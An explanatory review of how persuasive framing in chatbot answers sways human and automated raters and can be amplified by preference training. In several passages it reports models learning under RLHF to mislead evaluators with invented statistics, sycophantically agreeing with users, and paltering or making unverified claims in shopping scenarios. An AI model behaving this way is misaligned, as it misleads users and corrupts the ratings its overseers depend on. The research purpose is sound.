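# Persuasive framing in model answers: its effect on human ratings and on preference training

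## How ratings of text become training signals

Persuasive framing means choices of wording and argument that make a language model's answer more convincing without changing its substance, which is its correctness, relevance and practical use to the person who asked. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments. Raters score or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. If raters respond to framing as well as to substance, training may reward both.

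On LMArena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, one visitor received two answers about cake pans. The first equated a 9-inch round pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other correctly gave the difference in volume. The visitor voted for the first, although the rectangular pan holds about 1.8 times as much at equal depth. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, published the case and attributed the vote to the wrong answer's more confident look. That is the company's interpretation, since the vote didn't include a reason, and a seller of paid ratings has an interest in making free ones look bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes a case where an evaluator did give a written reason. The evaluator sided with a wrong answer about academic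 publishing because its "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

Single cases like these establish only that persuasion sometimes raises ratings without raising accuracy or helpfulness. Researchers want to know whether it does so systematically, and whether a model trained on such ratings becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate.

### From a comparison to a trained model

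For some tasks, a program can check a model's answer without human opinion, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. Lambert explains in his course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that developers turn to preferences where no such check exists, for instance to decide which of two explanations is clearer. They also rely on judging being easier than writing, since a person who could not write a good poem can often say which of two is better. The best-known procedure built on this idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers.

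The developer first collects comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale that allowed no tie. Lambert says that in practice almost everyone then reduces the grades to the labels "chosen" and "rejected". In his toy example, a rater prefers "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" to the single word "Paris". The labels do not show whether the rater valued the extra facts, checked the date, or just liked an answer that sounded informed.

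People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer a model writes during training, so the developer next fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The developer adjusts it to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one in as many of the collected pairs as possible. The difference between the two numbers represents the probability that a person would make that choice. Each answer's number has to reflect everything that influenced the raters, which on Lambert's list includes helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, length, format, the rater's culture and the interface.

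The last step trains the model that people will use, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In a simpler variant, best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Neither method gives the policy any information about the raters' reasons. If raters slightly favoured a confident tone in the comparisons, the reward model now scores that tone slightly higher, and repeated optimisation may enlarge the advantage.

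Language models can also supply the ratings. Anthropic trained the reward model for its assistant Claude 2 on human judgments of helpfulness and machine judgments of harmlessness (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). A language model prompted to compare or grade answers is an automated judge, and its susceptibility to framing matters, as a person's does, because its ratings become training signals.

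### Three scores for one answer

The same answer can have three separate scores, and Wen and colleagues supplied the notation for them in the experiment mentioned above. True quality is what the developer wants, such as the verdict of experts with unlimited time or, for a program, the result of a full set of tests. The human rating is what a person gives under actual conditions. The reward score is the reward model's estimate of that rating.

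Human ratings diverge from true quality when raters cannot spot a fault in the time available, and some faults are harder to spot than others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in model answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers reached 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether an answer contained a factual error. Good prose can also make checking seem unnecessary. The twelve participants in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions 39 percent of the time, which the paper attributes largely to how thorough and well written the answers were. The sample was small and the version of ChatGPT was an early one. Telling raters to prefer truthful answers does not obviously solve the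 problem, because raters who lack the means to check can only prefer answers that seem truthful.

The reward score is an imperfect estimate of the human rating, because the reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and raters disagree with one another and with themselves. Sharma and colleagues cite a 52-billion-parameter reward model that predicted about 72 percent of human choices in one widely used data set, where guessing would get 50 percent. Some of the shortfall is surely noise in the choices, which no model could predict. Lambert doubts that a single number can represent a rater's preferences at all. A theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947 allows this if the preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, but he thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold for raters, whose choices drift over time and depend on how someone frames the comparison.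 If he is right, there may be no fixed human rating for the reward score to estimate.

Training acts on the gap between true quality and the reward score, which reflects both the gap between true quality and human ratings and the gap between human ratings and the reward score. A policy that exploits errors peculiar to the reward model tends to produce text that people can see is bad. Wen and colleagues mention a summarisation system from 2017 that scored highly on an automatic measure even though its summaries were barely readable. A policy that exploits the weaknesses of human raters is much harder to catch, because a developer who reads a few samples is likely to share those weaknesses. Persuasive framing raises this second concern, since it can increase both the human rating and the reward score without improving true quality.

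### Why a higher rating proves little by itself

If a developer rewrites a set of answers in a more assertive voice and the ratings go up, the rewriting may have persuaded the raters, or it may have improved the answers. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive people thought an answer was and how good they thought it was, but cautioned that they couldn't tell whether assertiveness makes answers look good or good answers seem assertive. To show that framing raises ratings without improving substance, a researcher has to hold substance fixed or measure it separately.

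In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges a picture, a question and a proposed answer. They kept all three the same and varied only whether an explanation came with the answer and what kind. Any average change in the verdicts must therefore come from the explanation. But an explanation that defends a wrong answer may well contain false statements of its own, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the explanation's tone and content.

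Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. A simple comparison of ratings would have mixed this real difference with the effect of tone. The researchers therefore checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their error rates with those the crowdworkers reported. They concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, which seems right, since they had a hypothesis about the result. Still, they needed some estimate of the true error rate to compare the ratings with.

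Persuasion can make ratings more accurate, as when a clear explanation gets a doubtful rater to accept a right answer. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found ChatGPT's explanations important for judging whether its answers were reliable. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its answers to reading questions improved, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to mark themselves unsure. Assessing an explanation's effect on ratings therefore requires checking separately how it changes acceptance of right answers and of wrong ones.

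### Accepting more answers, or telling them apart less well

In this hypothetical example, a rater must accept or reject 200 answers, 100 correct and 100 wrong. The researcher knows which are correct from a gold label, a trusted verdict hidden from the rater. The table gives invented results for the rater under four conditions.

| How the answers present themselves | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Discriminability (d′) | Criterion (c) |
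|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| With informative explanations | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0 |
| With persuasive wording | 84 | 48 | 68% | 1.04 | −0.47 |
| With confusing wording | 52 | 48 | 52% | 0.10 | 0 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. It is 30 percent for plain answers and 48 percent for persuasive ones. Confusing wording is more harmful than persuasive wording, even though the two have the same false positive rate, because it leaves the rater close to guessing, accepting right and wrong answers almost equally often. Under persuasive wording, the rater still accepts far more of the right answers than the wrong ones.

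The last two columns express this difference. They come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people trying to spot faint signals. The theory supposes that each answer leaves the rater with some impression of soundness, stronger or weaker. Impressions of correct answers form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong answers form another, lower down and partly overlapping. The rater accepts whatever comes above a certain cut-off. Discriminability is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. If H is the share of correct answers accepted and F the false positive rate, then

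d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 0.5 is 0, z of 0.84 is about 1). A negative c means that the rater leans towards accepting.

In the table, persuasive wording leaves d′ unchanged, apart from rounding, and moves c well below zero. This is a criterion shift, in which the rater accepts all answers more readily but is as good as before at telling right from wrong. The false positive rate still rises by 18 points. Overall accuracy barely changes because the 14 additional right answers accepted nearly offset the 18 additional wrong ones.

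The same pattern appears in real data. Cai and colleagues tested 14 automated judges and found that, on average, a plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points and for right answers by 10.7. The criterion moved clearly towards acceptance, while average discriminability showed no clear change. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed nearly all of the effect.

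A change in the measured criterion may not mean that the rater's standards have changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in the classic experiments with human observers, researchers move the criterion by changing the payoffs for right and wrong responses while keeping the stimulus the same. Persuasive framing changes the stimulus. If it makes every answer seem somewhat sounder while the rater's standards stay fixed, both curves shift upwards together, and the formulas give the same d′ and c as if the rater had become more lenient. Acceptance rates alone therefore cannot distinguish the two.

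A criterion shift can harm preference training even when discriminability is unchanged, because training compares pairs of answers and the two answers may not be equally persuasive. Suppose the rater in the table judges pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and picks whichever leaves the stronger impression. If both answers are plainly worded, the model of two bell curves implies that the right answer wins about 77 times in 100. If only the wrong answer has the persuasive wording, and the wording lifts its impression by the 0.47 in the table, the right answer wins about 66 times in 100. The reward model is then trained on the rater's extra mistakes.

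Several kinds of study are needed to settle whether this happens in practice and whether it matters. A controlled experiment can show that a change of wording causes a change in ratings. An analysis of preference data can show whether raters favour such wording in the comparisons developers train on, but it can seldom show that the wording was the cause. Theoretical analysis can identify the conditions under which training would increase the effect, and a training run can show whether a particular policy became more convincing without becoming more correct.

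Tests for the same bias at different stages of training can give different results. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users who need correcting. In their preference data, a match with the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer people chose. Two forms of sycophancy became less common when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but some forms became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

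## Kinds of rhetorical move

An experimenter who changes an answer's wording but not its substance has to say exactly what changed. "Persuasive" is too loose a description because it covers devices as different as conceding a point and sounding confident. Linguists, philosophers and communication researchers defined many of these devices long before language models existed, and more exactly than everyday usage does, but AI researchers don't always use the terms in the same way.

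### Concession, reframing and redefinition

In a concession, a writer grants the other side a point before maintaining their own claim. Grote and colleagues (1997) described this as a relation between two true propositions, where the first leads the reader to expect a conclusion and the second leads the reader to expect that conclusion to be false. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) adopts this definition and gives the example "This dress is gorgeous, but it is expensive". The first half implies that the dress is worth buying, and the second implies that it isn't. Linguists call this an indirect concession, because the speaker leaves both implications unstated. In a direct concession, the second half denies the implication outright, as in "This dress is gorgeous, but I am not buying it".

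A sentence of the form "although A, B" isn't always an argument. In "Although it is December, there is no snow", the speaker is only expressing surprise at the weather. Musi and colleagues therefore count a concession as argumentative only if the speaker asserts B as their own view and B is open to dispute. For online debates, they narrow this to a sequence in which one person makes a point and a second person accepts it, then makes a claim that may conflict with it. An expert looked for this sequence in 980 uses of "but", "though", "however" and "while" on ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Only 229 qualified, so a program that counted those words would mostly count uses that don't fit the definition.

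The philosopher Chaïm Perelman gave two reasons why conceding a point might strengthen a speaker's position. The speaker has less left to defend, and also "exhibits his sense of fair play and his objectivity". Having less to defend is a substantive advantage, because a narrower claim is more likely to be true. But a speaker can look fair without narrowing anything, by conceding a point and then keeping the original claim unchanged. Experiments are needed to show whether readers respond to concessions.

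Reframing means presenting the same facts or question from an angle that favours one conclusion. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) draws on two older accounts of framing. The communication researcher Entman (1993) described framing as selecting some aspects of reality and emphasising them. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed that equivalent descriptions of the same facts can lead people to different judgments. For example, a surgeon who says that 90 percent of patients survive gives the same information as one who says that 10 percent die. Selection, unlike equivalent description, can change an answer's substance. A surgeon who mentions only the short recovery time leaves out something the patient needs to know.

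Redefinition means changing the meaning of a key term so that a claim becomes true or easier to defend. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described a version of it that he called "persuasive definition". *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an online entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, includes the key passage. Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning (what it applies to) from its emotive meaning (the approval or disapproval it carries). A persuasive definition changes what the word applies to but keeps the approval, to bring about "a redirection of people's attitudes". For example, a heavy drinker who insists that real temperance means wine at every meal and only a few whiskies in the evening still uses the word as praise, but no longer for restraint.

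Stevenson added that a persuasive definition usually makes a vague word more precise. Honest definitions do this too, so persuasive ones are hard to object to. In model answers, the redefined word does not need to be emotionally charged, and a technical term such as "accuracy" or "risk" works just as well.

### One wrong answer in five versions

Suppose that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it is right 99 percent of the time, for ill and healthy people alike. Someone tests positive and asks a chatbot how likely they are to have the disease. If 100,000 people take the test, 100 of them are ill and 99 of these test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 1 percent, or 999, also test positive. The chance of illness after a positive result is therefore

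99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percent.

The table gives five invented ways of writing a tempting wrong answer, 99 percent. The last column is a guess at what each wording would lead a hurried reader to think.

| Version | Wording | What a hurried reader may think |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The chance that you have the disease is 99%." | The figure matches the one I know for the test. |
| Confident tone | "The chance that you have the disease is 99%. The calculation is simple and leaves no room for doubt." | Checking would be a waste of time. |
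| Concession | "It is true that the disease is rare, and false alarms do happen. But the test is right 99% of the time, so the chance that you have the disease is 99%." | The answer has already taken the rarity into account. |
| Reframing | "Think of 100 people who take this test. It gives 99 of them the correct result and only one a wrong result. The chance that you have the disease is 99%." | I am probably one of the 99. |
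| Redefinition | "What 'the chance of disease' really means here is how reliably the test detects it. In that sense, the chance is 99%." | The chance is 99 percent, and the answer has even explained what that means. |

The concession fits Grote and colleagues' definition. Rarity (A) suggests that a positive result is weak evidence (C), and the test's record (B) suggests that it is strong. But the conceded fact is why the answer is wrong. The 99 percent figure would be right if half of the people who took the test were ill. A reader who had started to worry about rarity may stop worrying when the answer mentions it, although it had no effect on the figure.

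In the reframed version, the sentence about 100 people is true, but it describes everyone who takes the test. The person asking belongs to the much smaller group who tested positive, and within that group the test is wrong about ten times in eleven.

Redefinition gives a figure that is correct, but for a different question from the one the user asked. Suppose a user asks what share of the people who test positive for a disease have it, and the model answers that 99 percent of people with the disease test positive. A rater who checked only whether that statement was true would find no error, but the user would still have no answer and might leave convinced that they were almost certainly ill. A rater judging helpfulness should catch this if they remember what the user asked.

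The concession adds a relevant fact, the rarity of the disease, which a careful reader could use to work out the right answer. An experimenter who wanted to isolate the effect of the concession would have to put the same fact into the plain version. The moves also work just as well in correct answers, so a rater can't tell whether an answer is correct from the presence of a concession. For example, "The test is right 99% of the time, but the disease is so rare that most positive results come from healthy people, so your chance is about 9%" contains a concession and explains the mistake that the reader was likely to make.

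### Tone, flattery and selective truth

Assertive tone is the simplest move to define. The writer expresses more certainty on the same evidence. Flattery is harder to define because people often group it with agreement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), for example, put both under sycophancy in *Machine Bullshit*. Praising a user's grasp of statistics doesn't change the figure in the answer, but agreeing with the user's wrong guess of 99 percent does, so agreement changes the substance.

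Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In one of Liang and colleagues' shopping scenarios, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The model recommended the cheapest machine as one that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being corded and bagless. It did not mention that the product information did not specify the filter, or that another machine, for $34 more, definitely had a HEPA filter. In the medical example, a paltering answer would be "This test detects 99 of every 100 cases, so take your result seriously". This has the same effect as the redefinition, but the writer never mentions a change of meaning and lets the reader make the mistake.

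Weasel words are qualifiers too vague to commit the writer to a definite claim, such as "studies suggest" or "may help in some cases". Empty rhetoric is fluent text without content. In another example from Liang and colleagues, a red car is said to combine "style, charm, and adventure". They also count unverified claims. In one scenario, the model told a customer that all three microwave ovens had a quick-start button, though the information for one of them did not include this.

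Unverified claims and paltering fall outside persuasive framing in the strict sense because they can change an answer's substance. An unverified claim adds content that may be false, and paltering leaves out content that the user needs. Weasel words are hard to distinguish from honest caution, because "may" is the right word when the evidence is weak. Liang and colleagues' instructions to their automated judge list "might", "could", "some" and "many" among the signs of weasel wording, but an honestly cautious answer will also contain those words.

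### What the classifications sort

Researchers can use any of several classifications to label such moves in large numbers of answers. Cai and colleagues used a list of 41 persuasion techniques in their experiment on multimodal judges. Forty come from a list by Zeng and colleagues, and the last, packing an explanation with information, comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. The techniques include expert endorsement, storytelling, compliments and threats, and nine are labelled "unethical". Framing is a single item, grouped with priming and anchoring. The list omits concession and redefinition. Several items, such as doing someone a favour or making a small request before a larger one, suit dealings between two people better than a paragraph about a chart.

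Liang and colleagues' four types (empty rhetoric, paltering, weasel words and unverified claims) are based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of "bullshit", which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A reader can't observe the speaker's indifference in a text, so the four types are at best symptoms of it, and one answer may show several of them or none. Liang and colleagues measure indifference to truth separately, by comparing a model's claims with the probabilities it assigns to them. By that measure, a model that says 99 percent because its own estimate is 99 percent has made an honest mistake if that estimate is wrong.

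Theorists of argument treat persuasiveness as one of several merits an argument can have. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compares arguments on three dimensions. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is an argument's power to persuade an audience through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, suitable tone and good arrangement. Dialectical quality is how well an argument helps resolve a disagreement, which includes answering counterarguments.

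The concession version of the medical answer fits each classification differently. The list of 41 techniques has no entry for it. Under Liang and colleagues' scheme, it might count as an unverified claim, but because of its figure, not its concession. A judge of argument quality might rank it above the plain version on the rhetorical and dialectical dimensions, although its logic is no better. Three research teams, each using a different one of these classifications, could therefore all report how many "persuasive" answers a model gives but count different texts.

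### Scoring framing separately from facts

Giannouris and colleagues tested whether giving a model a goal changes how it presents a fixed set of facts. Their test set, JANUS, has 160 scenarios, each about someone facing a decision. Each scenario comes with six invented facts that the model must treat as true, three in favour of the decision and three against. The model writes two summaries from the same facts in the same order, one with a neutral instruction and the other with an instruction that gives it a role and a goal, for instance as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join a health plan. The second instruction doesn't tell the model how to pursue the goal.

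An automated judge then matches each sentence with the facts it expresses and scores the wording of every match. The score is 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. The framing score of a summary is the average over all its matches, and the result for a scenario is

framing shift = score of the goal-driven summary − score of the neutral summary.

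Giannouris and colleagues score framing separately from which facts appear, how much text each side gets, which facts come first and whether the numbers remain. In their health-plan scenario, one fact was that a family would pay at most $8,900 a year out of pocket. The goal-driven summary gave this as "just $8,900", which keeps the fact and the number, so only the framing score changes. Their definition of framing is narrower than Entman's, which includes selection and emphasis.

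The framing shift was positive and statistically significant in all 12 model configurations. It averaged 0.20, equivalent to one match in five moving a single step towards the goal. The goal-driven summaries still included 98.5 percent of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6 percent for the neutral ones, so a reviewer who checked only for missing facts would have noticed very little.

The separation is not perfect. The same health-plan summary claimed that the limits on out-of-network care kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. Giannouris and colleagues acknowledge that the framing score alone is not enough to identify such additions. The additions may also have been more likely because the goal-driven instruction, unlike the neutral one, did not tell the model to use only the supplied facts.

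The size of the shift also depends on the judge. When the researchers scored 100 matches themselves, they agreed with the judge on 79. With a different model as judge, the shift for one of the tested models rose from 0.185 to 0.294, though its direction stayed the same.

As a further check, two people compared summaries from the 25 pairs with the highest overall distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary was which. In 56 percent of the high-scoring pairs and 14 percent of the low-scoring pairs, they judged that the goal-driven summary gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. The overall score therefore appears to reflect something readers can notice, at least at the extremes.

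### How well people agree on the labels

Counting moves only makes sense if different people find them in the same places. A common measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Liang and colleagues took 30 scenarios and, for each of their four types, asked ten people whether the model's answer contained it. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric, 0.18 for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

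These values are very low. If raters found a given type in 80 percent of answers, two raters labelling at random at that rate would agree 68 percent of the time. An alpha of 0.03 corresponds to 69 percent agreement, and 0.18 to about 74 percent.

Part of the reason may be that participants saw the user's question and the model's answer, but not the background information the model had received. Someone who doesn't know that a fund is risky can't tell that "strong returns" is paltering. The types also overlap. One customer in the shopping scenarios wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the model said that two sets "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks, although their screen type was unspecified. Liang and colleagues present this as empty rhetoric, but it could equally be an example of weasel words or an unverified claim.

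Pooling many raters helps with some types more than others. If one rater's reliability is r, a standard formula from test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the average of k raters as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If we use alpha as a rough stand-in for r, the pooled ratings of ten raters have a reliability of about 0.69 for empty rhetoric and 0.55 for paltering, but only 0.24 for weasel words, so a majority vote on weasel words is still mostly noise.

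Liang and colleagues used an automated judge for their large counts. It matched the human majority in 70 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the type, and in every case where at least eight of the ten people agreed. In a follow-up study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning and accepted its verdicts about nine times in ten. The researchers concede that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them, so the high acceptance rate is weak evidence that people would reach the same verdicts on their own.

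Such a judge may be consistent where people are not, which makes it more useful for comparisons than for absolute counts. Liang and colleagues report that weasel words appeared in 91 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories and in 69 percent of another model's. The 91 percent depends heavily on what the judge counts as a weasel word. The difference between the models is more believable if the judge makes similar mistakes with both.

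Concessions are somewhat easier to identify, but still difficult. Musi and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each example, and agreement on a similar chance-corrected scale, Fleiss's kappa, was 0.31 in one sample and 0.22 in another. In an earlier pilot, workers given only a definition had marked concessions to imaginary opponents, so the researchers rewrote the guidelines to point out typical wording. ChatGPT-style answers often anticipate objections that the user never raised, so excluding concessions to imaginary opponents would leave out many that a researcher might want to count.

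Ocampo and colleagues used a data set of 13,952 comparisons of argument quality, each made by a single crowdworker. Their best model reached a kappa of 0.49 against these human choices, but because no pair was judged twice, there is no figure for human agreement to compare it with.

Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by writing a chosen move into an answer, so that they know its label from the start. Cai and colleagues told a model which of the 41 techniques to use in each explanation. Three other models then rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained. When the ratings were averaged over many explanations for each technique, the three models agreed closely on which techniques carried more rhetoric, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they rated only the amount of rhetoric, not its kind. A reader might still be unable to tell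 from a single explanation whether the model had been told to use storytelling, framing or an appeal to shared values.

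## Psychological experiments on concession, reframing and redefinition

Psychologists and communication researchers tested concession, reframing and redefinition in human-written text and speech long before chatbots existed. They usually gave two versions of a message to different groups, then compared what people believed or what they thought of the writer. Most of the messages were about policies, products or health, and the researchers had no verified correct answers to compare them with. The results therefore show whether a technique persuades people, but seldom whether it persuades them of something false.

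### Concession and rebuttal

Researchers study concession as part of "message sidedness". A one-sided message gives only arguments for its claim. A two-sided message also mentions an argument against it, and either rebuts that argument (refutational) or does not (nonrefutational). In a case for a new tram line, "The tram will be expensive, but it will cut traffic" is nonrefutational, while "Critics call the tram expensive, but it will cost less than widening the road" is refutational. The nonrefutational message is closer to a concession in the strict sense, because the writer accepts the objection.

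In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) found that refutational messages persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. The ranking was consistent across 17 messages, so it is unlikely to be due to one well-written text. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies, found the same ranking.

In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis, and he reports its main figures in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (correlation r = 0.08), and nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones across 65 studies (r = −0.05). Both effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, an r of 0.08 would mean that the refutational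 message persuaded about 54 in 100 readers and the one-sided message about 46 in 100.

The results differed between advertising and other messages. Outside advertising, messages that rebutted an objection also made the writer more credible, whereas mentioning an objection without rebutting it reduced persuasion and did not make the writer more credible. In advertising, mentioning an objection without rebutting it made the message more credible but no more persuasive. A plausible reason is that people expect advertisements to hide a product's flaws, so they are surprised when one admits a flaw. The audience's education and initial opinion made little difference.

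Pooling the two types of two-sided message hides the contrast between them. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled them in a review of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, based on 1,149 studies. The average effect of two-sidedness was almost exactly zero. The table compares this effect with those of four other choices from the review. Positive values favour the first version named, and the last column gives the range in which the effects found by 95 percent of similar future studies should fall.

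| Versions compared | Number of comparisons | Average r | Expected range in new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided or one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Stressing gains or stressing losses | 165 | 0.016 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Arguments spelled out or left implicit | 18 | 0.138 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

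Most of the ranges include zero, as do the ranges for 28 of the 30 choices in the review, so a move that helps on average may backfire in a particular message. The ranges remained wide even when O'Keefe and Hoeken looked only at particular kinds of audience or message.

### When a rebuttal deserves the higher rating

A rebuttal usually adds information. Someone who reads that the tram will cost less than widening the road has learned something relevant to the decision, and may be right to find the message more convincing. O'Keefe takes this view in a 2002 paper, arguing that a responsible arguer has a duty to defend a claim against objections, so the experiments show that good argumentative conduct and persuasive success go together. The bottom rows of the table support him to some extent, since better arguments and more evidence persuaded people more than two-sidedness did.

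His argument works only if the rebuttal is sound. The experiments in his meta-analysis compared messages that rebut an objection with messages that ignore it. To find out whether readers reward the rebuttal's content or just its presence, an experimenter would also need to test a message whose rebuttal fails, such as the wrong medical answer that conceded the disease was rare.

Other experiments suggest that readers catch bad arguments more often when they pay attention. O'Keefe describes many studies in which people read either strong or weak arguments on a topic that did or did not affect them. Strong arguments were generally more persuasive, and their advantage grew when the topic affected the reader. If this carries over to people who rate chatbot answers, they would be less likely to notice a failed rebuttal, because they are rating answers to strangers' questions, which often don't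 affect them.

Wolfe, Britt and Butler came closer to isolating the effect of concession in 2009. According to Musi and colleagues' summary, students agreed more with texts that presented and rebutted opposing arguments, rated those texts higher in quality and thought better of their writers. But adding a concession before the rebuttal did not make the argument seem any better. If that holds generally, the benefit of two-sided messages comes from the rebuttal, which can contain substantive arguments, and conceding the point first adds little.

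Musi and colleagues point out that the students were judging texts as outsiders. Someone in a dispute has something to lose by conceding a point, so a concession may matter more there. An experiment described in the online magazine Silicon Canals suggests that conceding at least changes how people see the speaker. In one version, a teacher acknowledged a concern from the reader's side before arguing against the reader. Compared with a control version, this raised ratings of how fair the teacher and the information seemed by 1.37 standard deviations, a very large effect. Praising the reader's intentions instead raised them by 0.56. These figures fit Perelman's idea that a concession displays fair play, but they come from a press account, and readers can find an opponent fair without changing their minds.

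### Concessions on a debating forum

On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to comments that succeed. Musi and colleagues used deltas to test whether concessions persuade people in real discussions. In their data, each comment or series of comments that won a delta was paired with whichever unsuccessful one from the same discussion had the most similar vocabulary. This kept the topic roughly constant but not the substance, since a good argument and a bad one can use much the same words.

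The expert who labelled the comments found 99 concessions in winning comments and 130 in losing ones. Crowdworkers labelled two other samples, with an expert settling close votes. Winning comments had 78 concessions and losing ones 101 in one of these samples, and the counts were 85 and 83 in the other. Musi and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in only one of the three samples, where concessions were rarer in winning comments. They conclude that concessions do not increase persuasion on the forum.

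Winning comments contained 43 percent of the expert's concessions, which is what one would expect if concessions made no difference either way, because they also contained 43 percent of the words that the researchers searched for. "But" and "while" together appeared 4,978 times in winning comments and 6,671 times in losing ones. Without adjusting for this difference, the raw counts make concessions look slightly harmful.

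Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions may have lost their effect on ChangeMyView because everybody makes them. The forum's rules require courtesy and a willingness to understand the other side, so readers may see "I agree with you, but" as routine. Alternatively, people may concede more when the opposing case is strong, which would itself make them less likely to win. A study that only counts concessions in existing comments can't rule this out.

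The researchers also ran their program on comments from Yahoo News articles, which expert annotators had marked for persuasive language or an intent to persuade. It found concessions in 49 percent of the comments marked persuasive and in 33 percent of the others. The program was unreliable, and in the final test on ChangeMyView only 38 percent of the passages it flagged as concessions were concessions. Still, the difference between the two data sets matters for ratings of chatbot answers, because a delta records that someone changed their mind, whereas the Yahoo label records what an onlooker thought of the language. A rater who compares answers to somebody else's question is more like the onlooker, and may reward a concession that would not have persuaded the person who asked.

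### Equivalent descriptions of the same facts

The best-known experiment on reframing is the "Asian disease problem", which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the first programme, although it would leave the same 200 survivors as programme A.

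Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people avoid risks when they think about gains and seek them when they think about losses. Describing the outcomes as gains rather than losses raised the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half the original size.

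Some critics doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect remained after such clarifications. The dispute shows how hard it is to change the wording without changing the meaning, even in a problem of a few lines.

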